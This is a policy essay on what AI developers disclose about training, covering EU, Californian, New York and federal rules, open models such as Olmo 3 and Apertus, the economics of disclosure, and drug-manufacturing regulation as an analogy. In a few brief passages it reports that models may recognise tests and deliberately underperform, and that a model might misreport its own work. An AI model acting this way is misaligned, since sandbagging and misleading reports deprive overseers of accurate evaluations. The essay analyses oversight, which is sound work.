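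Confidential disclosure is of little use unless regulators have enough qualified people to read what companies send, and the EU's AI Office may not. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

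### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time a developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework for managing these risks.

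SB 53's required disclosures do not include training details. A developer could comply without mentioning its training data or rewards, unless its framework or risk assessment depended on them.

A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The required explanation largely meets NTIA's objection to unexplained gaps.

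SB 53 also requires developers to report some information confidentially. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These filings are exempt from public records requests. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Because SB 53 covers internal use, it applies to models at a stage when the EU rules may not yet apply, according to the Commission official.

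AB 2013, another California law in force since the same date, covers training data for generative AI systems in general, whatever their size or danger. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data include copyrighted or similarly protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
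- whether they include personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a program generated.

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information in twelve categories. It has no confidential tier, no general exception for trade secrets and no penalty of its own, but it exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence.

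New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it focuses on the largest developers' safety frameworks and on incidents. Under the RAISE Act, developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could lead someone outside the company to examine records the public never sees.

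### The White House accord and federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might look at training records, but the reported terms don't include publishing training details. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

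Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill with much stronger sanctions. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would reach California's maximum under SB 53 in four days.

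In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The plan would give the federal government a closer look at this practice while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

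The proposal covers the use of AI models in training, which older documentation mostly missed. AI models can write training examples, grade answers and produce the code that runs the training, so a fault in one model could affect its successor. The EU's Code already covers some of this. Signatories' Model Reports must describe how a model is used, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models, and their six-month plans must mention the use of AI to improve the model. The Form also has space to list the models that generated synthetic data. The proposal would therefore give American officials access to information that the AI Office should already be getting about models on the EU market.

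### What companies have filed about their training data

Requirements to summarise training data are the best test so far of disclosure laws, because the summaries are public. In the EU, developers fill in a European Commission template covering their main data sources, including the most heavily scraped web domains, and how they processed the data. According to Mondaq, they must also explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and what they did to remove illegal content. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Mondaq also notes that the Commission won't audit the underlying content, though it can act on complaints and alerts from its scientific advisers.

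Many summaries were missing when enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers had found 39 by 7 August 2026 and thought about 20 more models should have had one. On those figures, roughly a third were missing, even leaving out older models. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission has also questioned whether leading companies comply, because their disclosures remain vague.

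*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's filing under AB 2013, California's training data transparency law. OpenAI lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would fit almost any frontier model. It doesn't tell copyright holders explicitly whether it used their work, or disclose whether the data include private information. Orr thinks copyright lawsuits have encouraged this vagueness, since a developer that names its sources may help people who want to sue it.

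xAI went further and challenged AB 2013 in court. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and compel it to speak, in violation of the First. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The trade secret argument is hard to square with filings as general as OpenAI's, but it would carry more weight against a law that demanded precise data mixes or filters in public.

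Orr mainly argues that more detailed lists would not solve the problem. A list shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer included it, and people who want to challenge a decision need to know the reason for it. He points to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and outsiders don't know what rules these crawlers follow to find new pages or decide which to collect first. A full list of the collected pages would not reveal those rules. Research on other crawlers suggests that such rules can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions.

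He also argues that developers build datasets through improvised, repeated decisions, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly. Readers never learn which alternatives the developer considered. This is a good reason to keep records during the work, as Gebru and colleagues intended with datasheets.

Orr's criticism applies more to public summaries than to the EU's confidential documentation. The Form includes reasons for the main training choices and an account of how the developer selected its data, although 200 words written after the fact could easily become the tidy story he distrusts. His argument is also limited when it comes to safety, where inspectors need both the reasons and evidence of what the developer did, because companies can invent good reasons more easily than a dataset.

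### Two ways of choosing what to disclose

The laws already separate public from confidential information, and they decide what developers must disclose in two ways. Some set a fixed list that applies to every model they cover, regardless of its dangers. Others require whatever information supports the developer's judgement that the model's risk is acceptable. Most of the required training details are in the fixed lists, while the risk-based rules mainly cover tests, safeguards and safety arguments. The EU's Model Report comes closest to combining the two approaches, but it doesn't require developers to work out systematically which training choices affect safety.

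| Provision | What the public gets | What others get in confidence | How it selects details | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation, using the Form | Nothing required | Most items for officials on request; fewer for downstream providers | Fixed list | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU summary of training content | Data sources and processing | Nothing further in the summary itself | Fixed template | As above |
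| EU Model Report, under the Code | A summary where needed, with sensitive material removed | The full report, for the AI Office | Mainly by risk | As above, for breaching the Act; the Code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report and framework, with redactions explained | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, for the state | Mainly by risk, with a short fixed list | $1 million per violation |
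| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data in twelve categories | Nothing | Fixed list | None of its own |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports, for the state | Mainly by risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No training details in the reported terms | Access for an external auditor | Internal controls | None |

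## What speaks for and against publishing every training detail?

Requiring developers to publish everything about how they trained a model is attractive because nobody would need to work out which details matter for safety. But it has a serious drawback, because rivals, litigants and people who want to misuse the model would read the same documents as safety researchers. Many of the benefits come as soon as one competent outsider can see the details, while most of the harms arise only when everybody can.

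### The case for publishing everything

Researchers have identified some training choices that make a model less safe, but they have no complete list, and a detail can look irrelevant until someone needs it to explain a strange result. Ettinger and colleagues mention an example from reinforcement learning research, in which rewards unrelated to the right answer raised some models' test scores as much as genuine rewards did. This can happen when a model has already seen the test questions earlier in training. The leading experiments of this kind used models whose developers had released the weights but not the data, so a researcher who knew everything about the rewards could still have drawn the wrong conclusion. A rule that required developers to disclose their reward design but not their data would leave researchers open to the same mistake.

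Publishing training records allows outsiders, such as graduate students, to find problems that no inspector has thought of. Opponents of publication can argue that developers only need to keep complete records and hand them over on request, which works for problems that somebody already suspects.

Selective disclosure lets a developer leave out whatever embarrasses it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic points out that companies evaluate their own models, decide which failures matter and choose what the public learns. Outsiders therefore can't tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. Longer documents don't solve this if the developer still chooses what goes in them. After reading a 120-page document full of statistics, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, could defend its conclusions only by supposing there were other, unpublished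 reasons for them.

If developers had to publish every training detail, a dishonest company could still leave things out, but every omission would break the rules. A shorter list of required details would work the same way, as long as someone other than the developer wrote it. This is therefore a good argument against letting developers choose what to disclose, but a weaker one for making them disclose everything.

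Full publication would also let outsiders reproduce a model and work out why it failed. Very few could afford to repeat a frontier training run, but others could do cheaper investigations with only part of the record. They could search the data for the source of a false claim, compare versions of the model saved before and after a behaviour appeared, or repeat one short stage of post-training with a single change.

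Published details would make models easier to compare only if developers reported them in the same way. Two companies could publish everything and still confuse readers if one counted its training data before removing duplicates and the other counted it afterwards. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue for standard topics, consistent methods and a regular schedule. Both have spent decades working on company reporting about subjects such as climate change, and both have ties to Partnership on AI, whose draft recommendations they discuss.

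One proposed test, borrowed from financial reporting, would require a company to disclose only facts whose omission could change what the report's main readers decide. A benchmark score may affect a researcher's decision but not an investor's. Comparability is therefore a better argument for a common reporting format than for publishing every detail.

### What fully open models have made possible

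A few developers have tried publishing nearly everything, including the Allen Institute for AI with Olmo 3, and EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre with Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swiss model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The Swiss team released the code, the test suites, intermediate versions of the model and scripts for rebuilding the training data. The Olmo 3 team released the data itself, including the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which it drew the pre-training mix, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for researchers with little computing power.

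These releases support several kinds of research that outsiders can't do on a closed model:

- **Tracing.** Researchers can trace Olmo 3's chains of thought back to texts in its training data, which was impossible with other reasoning models when it came out, according to Ettinger and colleagues.
- **Timing.** The first model in the series, which *OLMo* (2024) describes, came with more than 500 intermediate versions, saved every 1,000 training steps. The team also released tools for seeing which data the model processed at each step. A researcher can find out when a behaviour appeared and what the model had just learned from.
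- **Rewards.** The Olmo 3 team applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, after removing overlaps between the new tasks and the earlier training data. Researchers can then be more confident that an improvement came from the rewards.
- **Memorisation.** To stop Apertus from reciting its training texts, the Swiss team left some tokens out of the learning signal. The team found that this worked even for texts that the model had processed 128 times. Outsiders can check the claim because they can find out what those texts were. The team also prepared artificial texts for research on memorisation and on poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour.

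This work is useful, but much of it comes from the teams that built the models, and it mostly concerns data, memorisation and test scores. In these examples, no outsider used the published details to discover a dangerous behaviour.

Neither the larger Olmo 3 model nor Apertus is near the frontier in size. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for Olmo 3 and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Apertus. Both are below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and far below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

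| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32 billion weights) | Apertus Instruct (70 billion) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 96.2 | 36.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |

Apertus did badly in mathematics and programming, probably because its team put more effort into languages and didn't train it to reason at length. Olmo 3 did much better, coming close to a large company's model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Publishing everything therefore doesn't prevent a team from building a good model.

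The result also gives commercial developers a reason to worry, because their competitors could use a good published recipe too. The Allen Institute is a non-profit and the Swiss team works at public institutions, so neither loses much when others copy its methods. Fully open models are good evidence that full publication is feasible and helps research, but they can't show how it would affect a company that sells access to a frontier model, or how much a published recipe for such a model would help someone dangerous.

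### Which details do harm, and to whom?

Some companies in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* said they withheld information about data because of legal exposure and details of the model to protect trade secrets. A few lacked information because an outside party had never given it to them. Publishing different training details causes different harms, and disclosing them confidentially to a regulator or evaluator prevents some of these harms much better than others.

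| Harm | Details most likely to cause it | Does confidential disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets and help to rivals | Data mix, filter code, reward design, settings, failed experiments | Mostly, if the recipient can keep a secret |
| Help with misuse | Lists of dangerous texts removed from the data, examples from refusal training, known gaps in safeguards | Mostly, though a leak could be serious |
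| Copying of the model | The full recipe with data and code, and above all the weights | Mostly; reviewers rarely need to take the weights away |
| Contaminated tests | Test questions, answer keys, and training tasks that closely resemble them | Almost entirely |
| Legal exposure | Names of data sources, copyrighted works, personal information | Only partly, since officials may act on what they read |
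| Overloaded readers | The total volume | Only partly, since officials also run out of time |

Protecting trade secrets is the most convincing reason not to publish every training detail. Developers run many expensive experiments to find a good data mix or reward design, and a rival could copy the result for free. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include two Google DeepMind researchers, proposes addressing this by sending different information to different readers. Governments would receive details of the data, filters, reward functions and training techniques. Independent experts and other developers would receive only information about risks, accidents and safeguards, and developers would have to share their own information to receive any.

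Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions more closely both reduces risk and improves the product. If a company keeps secret a way to prevent a dangerous behaviour, competitors that don't know it will have less safe models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative online post, cites several accounts that frontier developers keep some of their safety research internal.

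Fear of misuse justifies withholding only a few training details. OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld most of GPT-4's. But a criminal can do very little with a learning rate or a data mix without an enormous number of chips. Releasing weights is far more dangerous, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and train it further.

The exceptions are details that are dangerous in themselves. A list of the weapons-related texts a developer removed from its data would also be a reading list for someone building a weapon. Examples from refusal training might help an attacker find requests the model won't refuse. The developer can still publish how much text it removed and how it tested the result.

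Contamination is a reason to keep test questions private but disclose what is in the training data. If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data. But outsiders can detect contamination only if they know what the training data contained. *OLMo* notes that Meta reported that Llama 2's training data included questions from MMLU. A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the questions private and publishing how much they overlap with the training data.

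Legal exposure differs from the other harms of disclosure because it may help someone with a legitimate complaint, such as a novelist who learns that a company used her books without permission. Society has a much weaker interest in sparing companies justified lawsuits than in protecting their inventions. Filing the details confidentially protects the company from the novelist, but not necessarily from the authority that receives the file.

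The Apertus team avoided much of the problem by using only openly available sources and leaving out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It also applied the owners' January 2025 choices to older copies of the web, including those made before the owners had objected. A developer can select data this way for its next model but can't easily undo the training of its current one.

### Would anyone read it all?

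*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed evidence on laws that make lenders, doctors, sellers and police give people information before a decision, and concluded that such laws regularly fail. One reason is that a single document can contain more than its reader can absorb. Another is that disclosures accumulate, so people can't keep up even when each document is manageable. The paper's example is an imagined man who reads every disclosure he meets in one day, from the warning on his toaster to his newspaper's privacy policy, and falls asleep over his mortgage papers. Simpler language helps less than reformers hope, because explaining a complicated matter in simple words takes more words. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

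Some of their examples concern companies that technically comply but leave out important information. European law requires a leaflet in every medicine package that lists the possible side effects, yet one study found that 40% of leaflets didn't indicate how likely any of them was. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment. An AI developer could likewise comply with a full disclosure rule by mentioning a training error on page 200 without reporting what share of the training it affected.

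Their most relevant example for AI is the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics. Colleges struggle with the definitions, and they report total crimes instead of rates, which makes big colleges look worse than small ones. A college that encourages students to report crimes will also record more of them, so "virtuous colleges look dangerous". Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it reported that its graders had seen some of its models' chains of thought, because a developer that never checks for such errors has none to report.

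The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede some of these themselves, acknowledging that people who regularly make the same kind of decision become expert at it and that very simple information can be effective. When restaurants in Los Angeles County had to put a hygiene grade in the window, customers paid attention and restaurants became cleaner.

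The critique therefore applies much better to customers than to specialists. Few customers would benefit from a frontier model's full training record, but a professional evaluator of such models might, and could search it with software instead of reading it all. Customers may be better off with the specialist's assessment.

Documentation can also be too long and still contain too little information about training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one for their predecessor. Yet Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found only the "expected vague description of the training data" in it. The card named broad categories such as public web pages, data from third parties and data from users who had agreed to share it.

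### Why the safest developers don't force the others to disclose

In theory, competition could make a duty to disclose unnecessary, but this often fails in practice. If customers prefer safer models, the safest developer gains by publishing its details, and readers then become more suspicious of everyone who stays silent. The next safest developer now has a reason to publish, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why it often fails.

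Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they assume that each developer that doesn't disclose its score has the average score of the non-disclosing group. The developers decide one after another whether to disclose, starting with the highest-scoring.

| Developer deciding | Scores still silent | Credit for staying silent | Kept if disclosure is free | Kept if disclosure costs 25 |
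|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 | 75 |
| 80 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| 60 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| 40 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −5 |

If disclosure is free, developers disclose in order from the highest score to the second lowest. For example, five developers might score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, with readers assuming that each silent developer has the average score of the silent group. That average starts at 60, so the developer at 100 discloses to get credit for its higher score. The average of the others then falls to 50, so the developer at 80 discloses, followed by those at 60 and 40. The last developer gains nothing by staying silent, because readers can work out that its score is 20.

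Now suppose disclosure takes 25 points from a developer through lost secrets, legal risk and staff time. The developer at 100 still discloses, since it keeps 75 and would get only 60 by staying silent. The developer at 80 also discloses, since it keeps 55 and would get 50 by staying silent. But the developer at 60 would keep only 35, so it stays silent and gets 40. The process stops there, with three silent developers whom readers can't tell apart. The developer at 20 gains the most, because readers credit it with 40.

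If disclosure cost 15 instead of 25, the developer at 60 would keep 45 and disclose as well. It would also disclose at a cost of 25 if readers assumed from the start that only the two worst developers would stay silent. Readers would then value a silent developer at 30, less than the 35 the developer at 60 would keep by disclosing, and their assumption would turn out to be correct. The same costs can therefore lead to more or less disclosure, depending on what readers expect.

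Dranove and Jin cite Boyan Jovanovic's result that compulsory disclosure is wasteful if sellers stay silent only because of its cost. In the example, forcing the last three developers to disclose would cost 75 points in total and only move credit from the one at 20 to the one at 60. But the calculation leaves out people who never bought the model. They may suffer if it is unsafe, and they benefit if customers or officials learn to avoid the developer at 20.

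### Where the unravelling argument fails for AI

Unravelling works only if readers can verify what developers disclose. If the developer at 20 can claim to be at 100 and nobody can tell, sensible readers will discount every such claim, and the developer that really is at 100 gains little from telling the truth. Readers of a system card usually can't check which texts a developer filtered out or what its graders saw.

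Test results are easier to check than training details, but they can be misleading. Redwood Research argues that current assessments of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear. Models may recognise that they are being tested, and some could deliberately underperform.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman and Milgrom's theory to AI. It argues that when customers can easily switch between similar products, a company may attract more use by seeming trustworthy than by supplying information people can verify. The paper is mainly about the answers AI products give, but a long and polished system card could also make a company seem trustworthy.

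Bad news is also hard to trust when it can't be verified. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing developers who each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. If one discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe, the other has reason to distrust the warning, even though the danger may be real. The model is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real companies would act this way.

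The theory also assumes that sellers know their own quality. Anthropic didn't know for a long time that its reward code had access to some chains of thought. Once readers realise that a silent developer may not have looked for problems, silence becomes weaker evidence of bad news, and developers that are withholding bad news become harder to identify. A mandate may make this worse. Dranove and Jin point to models in which compulsory disclosure leads sellers to investigate less, as when a drug company that must publish every study of side effects runs fewer of them. A rule requiring developers to publish all known training errors would therefore also need to require them to look for errors.

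Several other assumptions are doubtful for AI:

- **Quality has one dimension.** A model may resist misuse well but give misleading accounts of its own work, so readers can't put developers in a single order. If a law covers only one of these qualities, developers may neglect the other.
- **Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality.** Many customers care more about price and capability than about risks to other people.
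- **Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.** Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average when it publishes no results. Users of a familiar chatbot may do the same.
- **Buyers know the range of quality on offer.** Disclosure can instead lower their opinion of a whole industry. Cigarette makers all had a reason to stay quiet about the long-term harm of smoking, even those with less harmful brands. A developer with relatively few training accidents might fear the same effect.

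A developer whose model does well today may also hesitate to publish details because readers will expect the same details about its next model, which may turn out worse. In practice, unravelling doesn't seem to be happening. In the December 2025 transparency index, the five frontier companies all ranked in the middle, and several were less open than the year before.

### How critics can make silence the safer choice

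Disclosure exposes developers to criticism. Reviewers can attack the errors and weak arguments in a poor system card, but they have much less to write about when a developer publishes nothing. If they treat the first developer more harshly than the second, they encourage both to publish less.

The five-developer example shows the danger if criticism adds 20 points to the existing cost of 25. The developer at 100 would keep only 55 after disclosing, but gets 60 while everyone is silent. So none of the five discloses, and readers learn nothing about any of them.

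The problem could grow as models become more capable. A government may be more willing to halt a project if the developer itself admits that the model is dangerous, so a candid model card could harm the developer far more than bad publicity would. Developers with the most serious risks to report would then have the strongest reasons to play them down.

Critics can avoid this without going easy on bad cards by making sure that developers who stay silent fare no better. A reviewer who faults Anthropic for exposing chains of thought to its graders can also name the competitors that haven't said whether they made the same mistake, and treat their models as possibly more dangerous for that reason. Reviewers can also praise the good parts of a weak card, and ask the developer to show any private evidence behind its conclusions to an evaluator it trusts.

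*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests two more ways to change the incentives. Some damaging reports could go to rivals and outside experts without the developer's name, although the government would normally know it. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. In the example, if a silent developer forfeited a deposit worth 20 points, it would lose as much as a disclosing developer loses from criticism, so the developers at 100 and 80 would disclose again.

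## How does drug regulation decide which manufacturing details matter?

Risk-based disclosure needs a method for deciding which details are critical, and drug regulation already has one. A company studies how each production step affects the finished medicine. It can then propose a list of details that will be legally binding, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. If the company can't reasonably rule out that a detail affects quality, the detail goes on the list.

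The method comes from three guidelines by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. Q8 covers developing a medicine and its production process, Q9 covers risk, and Q12 covers changes after approval. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopt the guidelines. The FDA treats them as recommendations, but the conditions in an approved application bind the company.

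### Quality by design

A drug company can follow one fixed recipe exactly and test samples of the finished product. Regulators still accept this "minimal" approach, according to ICH's *Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions & Answers (R5)* (2024), but they encourage companies to go further. A company that only follows one recipe doesn't learn what would happen if the powder arrived damper than usual or the mixer ran faster.

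Quality by design is the more ambitious approach. FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009) states its premise that "quality cannot be tested into products", so companies have to build it in by understanding the manufacturing process. They do this in five steps, working backwards from what the patient needs.

The company first writes a target profile of the medicine it wants to make. The profile includes how patients will take the medicine, the dose, how the drug should be delivered in the body, and how pure and stable the product must be.

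Next, the company identifies the medicine's **critical quality attributes**, the properties that must stay within limits for it to have the desired quality. For a tablet, these are usually purity, strength, stability and drug release. A skin patch also has to stick, and an injection has to be sterile. The list can change as the company learns more about the product.

**Critical process parameters.** The company then looks for the production settings that change a critical quality attribute when varied. Properties of the ingredients, such as particle size, can also affect these attributes. FDA's sample diagram for a tablet has more than 30 candidates, including the spray rate, the air flow in the dryer, the speed of the press and the operator's training. A team of experts ranks the candidates using existing knowledge and early data, then runs experiments on those near the top.

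These experiments often vary several settings at once, because settings can interact. In one of FDA's examples, a company dries granules and measures an unwanted breakdown product. The effect of temperature on this product depends on how damp the granules were at the start, but not on their size. Experiments that changed only one setting at a time could easily miss this interaction.

The company can use the results to map a "design space", the combinations of settings that reliably give a good product. FDA illustrates this with two variables that affect how well a tablet dissolves. When the first is at 46, the second can range from 0 to 1.5, and when the second is at 0.8, the first can range from 43 to 54. The safe area has a curved edge, so a company may prefer to register a simpler rectangle inside it (44 to 53 for the first variable and 0 to 1.1 for the second), even though this excludes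 some safe combinations. A design space can also cover how a condition changes over time, such as the moisture of granules during drying. Impurities may form if the granules stay too damp, and the particles may wear down if they dry too fast.

Once the regulator approves a design space, the company can adjust its process within that space without this counting as a change. It normally needs to go back to the regulator before moving outside it. A company that develops the design space on small equipment must justify applying it to full-scale production. It must also explain which variables it included and point out any that it never varied during development.

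Finally, the company writes a control strategy, which is its plan for keeping production under control. The plan can combine limits on ingredients and settings with tests during production and of the finished product. At a minimum, it has to control the critical process parameters and critical material properties.

Only some of this is required. A company can use quality by design to develop a medicine without proposing a design space, and most companies work somewhere between the minimal approach and the full version. FDA decides how much freedom to grant based on the knowledge a company demonstrates, regardless of how much data supports it.

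### How companies score risks

Companies can't run experiments on every variable, so they need a way to decide where to start. EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) sets out two principles. Companies should base their risk assessments on scientific knowledge and link them to the protection of patients, and they should put more effort and documentation into larger risks. They should start an assessment by asking what might go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be.

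One common tool is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. A team lists the ways in which each step could fail, then rates every failure for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detectability. Q9 leaves the arithmetic open, but companies commonly rate each factor on a scale such as 1 to 10, with 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect, and multiply:

risk score = severity × occurrence × detectability

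Suppose a blender might run too slowly, leaving some tablets with too much of the drug and others with too little. The team rates this 8 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it is rare, and 3 for detectability because a later test would probably catch it, which gives a score of 48. Tablets with chipped edges might get 3 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detectability, for a score of 60, which ranks chipped edges above a wrong dose.

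The ratings are also partly guesswork. If a second team rated the slow blender one point higher on each factor, its score would be 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, more than twice the first team's. The precise total can hide how much it depends on the raters' opinions.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, lists "high levels of subjectivity" among the problems that led ICH to revise Q9. The revision took effect in Europe in July 2023. EMA's text warns that subjectivity can affect every stage of risk management, especially when people identify hazards and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It attributes the problem to bias, differing perceptions of risk, vague questions and badly designed scoring scales. Companies can't eliminate subjectivity, but they are supposed to reduce it by examining their assumptions and using as much relevant data as possible.

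Under the revision, companies should also assess risks more formally when a decision is important, the process is complex or they know little about the hazards. A formal assessment might involve a team from several departments, a trained facilitator and a separate written report. A shortage of staff or money is not a valid reason for a less formal assessment, and a company can't use a risk assessment to justify a practice that the rules otherwise forbid.

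Even with this advice, two teams may still disagree on whether to score a failure 7 or 8. Scores are more useful for choosing what to study first than for proving that something is harmless. Under Q8, experiments come after the ranking, and their results can overturn it.

### Established conditions and reporting categories

After a drug is approved, companies replace old machines, switch suppliers and move to larger factories. A regulator that reviewed none of these changes might miss a dangerous one, but reviewing them all would leave it little time for other work and discourage improvements.

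FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021) divides a drug application into established conditions and supportive information. It defines established conditions as "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality". A company must tell the regulator if it changes one. Supportive information helps reviewers understand the manufacturing process, but the company can change the details described there without making a submission.

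The company first decides which items are established conditions. All critical process parameters normally qualify, along with any other parameter whose effect on quality "cannot be reasonably excluded". The company then assesses how risky a change to each one would be, which determines the reporting category. The regulator reviews both decisions.

| Reporting category | What the company must do | Usual US equivalent |
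|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Wait for the regulator to approve the change | Prior approval supplement |
| Moderate notification | Notify the regulator, then typically wait 30 days | "Changes being effected in 30 days" |
| Low notification | Notify the regulator without a waiting period, or in a yearly report | "Changes being effected" or annual report |
| Not reported | Record the change internally, where inspectors can check it | None |

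A company can also agree on a protocol with the regulator for a change it expects to make later. The protocol sets out the tests and the results that would count as a pass. If the change passes, the company can usually report it in a lower category than it otherwise could.

FDA expects a suitably detailed description of the whole manufacturing process, however short the list of established conditions is, and warns companies not to use Q12 as a reason to provide less. So a company that decides a detail isn't critical is free to change it, but still has to include it in the application.

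### A worked example: blending a powder

To make tablets, a company often mixes the powdered drug with other ingredients before pressing the mixture. If it mixes them badly, some tablets will contain more of the drug than others. An annex to EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle* (2020) illustrates the reasoning with invented examples of this step at three levels of knowledge.

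| Item | With little study | After designed experiments | With a real-time analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of drug particles | 20–50 µm; prior approval to widen | 5–200 µm; moderate notification to widen | 5–200 µm; moderate notification to widen |
| Moisture in the drug | Below 1.0%; moderate notification | Not an established condition | Not an established condition |
| Mixing principle | Diffusion mixing; prior approval | Diffusion mixing; prior approval | Diffusion mixing; prior approval |
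| Type of blender | V-shaped; moderate notification | V-shaped; low notification | Not reported |
| Speed | 20 rpm; moderate notification | 10–20 rpm; moderate notification | Typically 15 rpm; not an established condition |
| Time | 20 minutes; moderate notification | 15–25 minutes; moderate notification | Typically 20 minutes; not an established condition |
| Test for even mixing | Laboratory test; moderate notification | None at this step | Near-infrared analyser; prior approval |
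| Limit on variation between samples | Below 5%; moderate notification | None at this step | Below 5%; moderate notification |

In the first version, the company has a working recipe but hasn't explored much beyond it. It has never tried particles smaller than 20 µm or larger than 50 µm, which might mix unevenly or change how the tablet dissolves, so it needs approval to widen its 20–50 µm range. It can narrow the range with only a low notification, since the narrower range lies inside the one it already uses.

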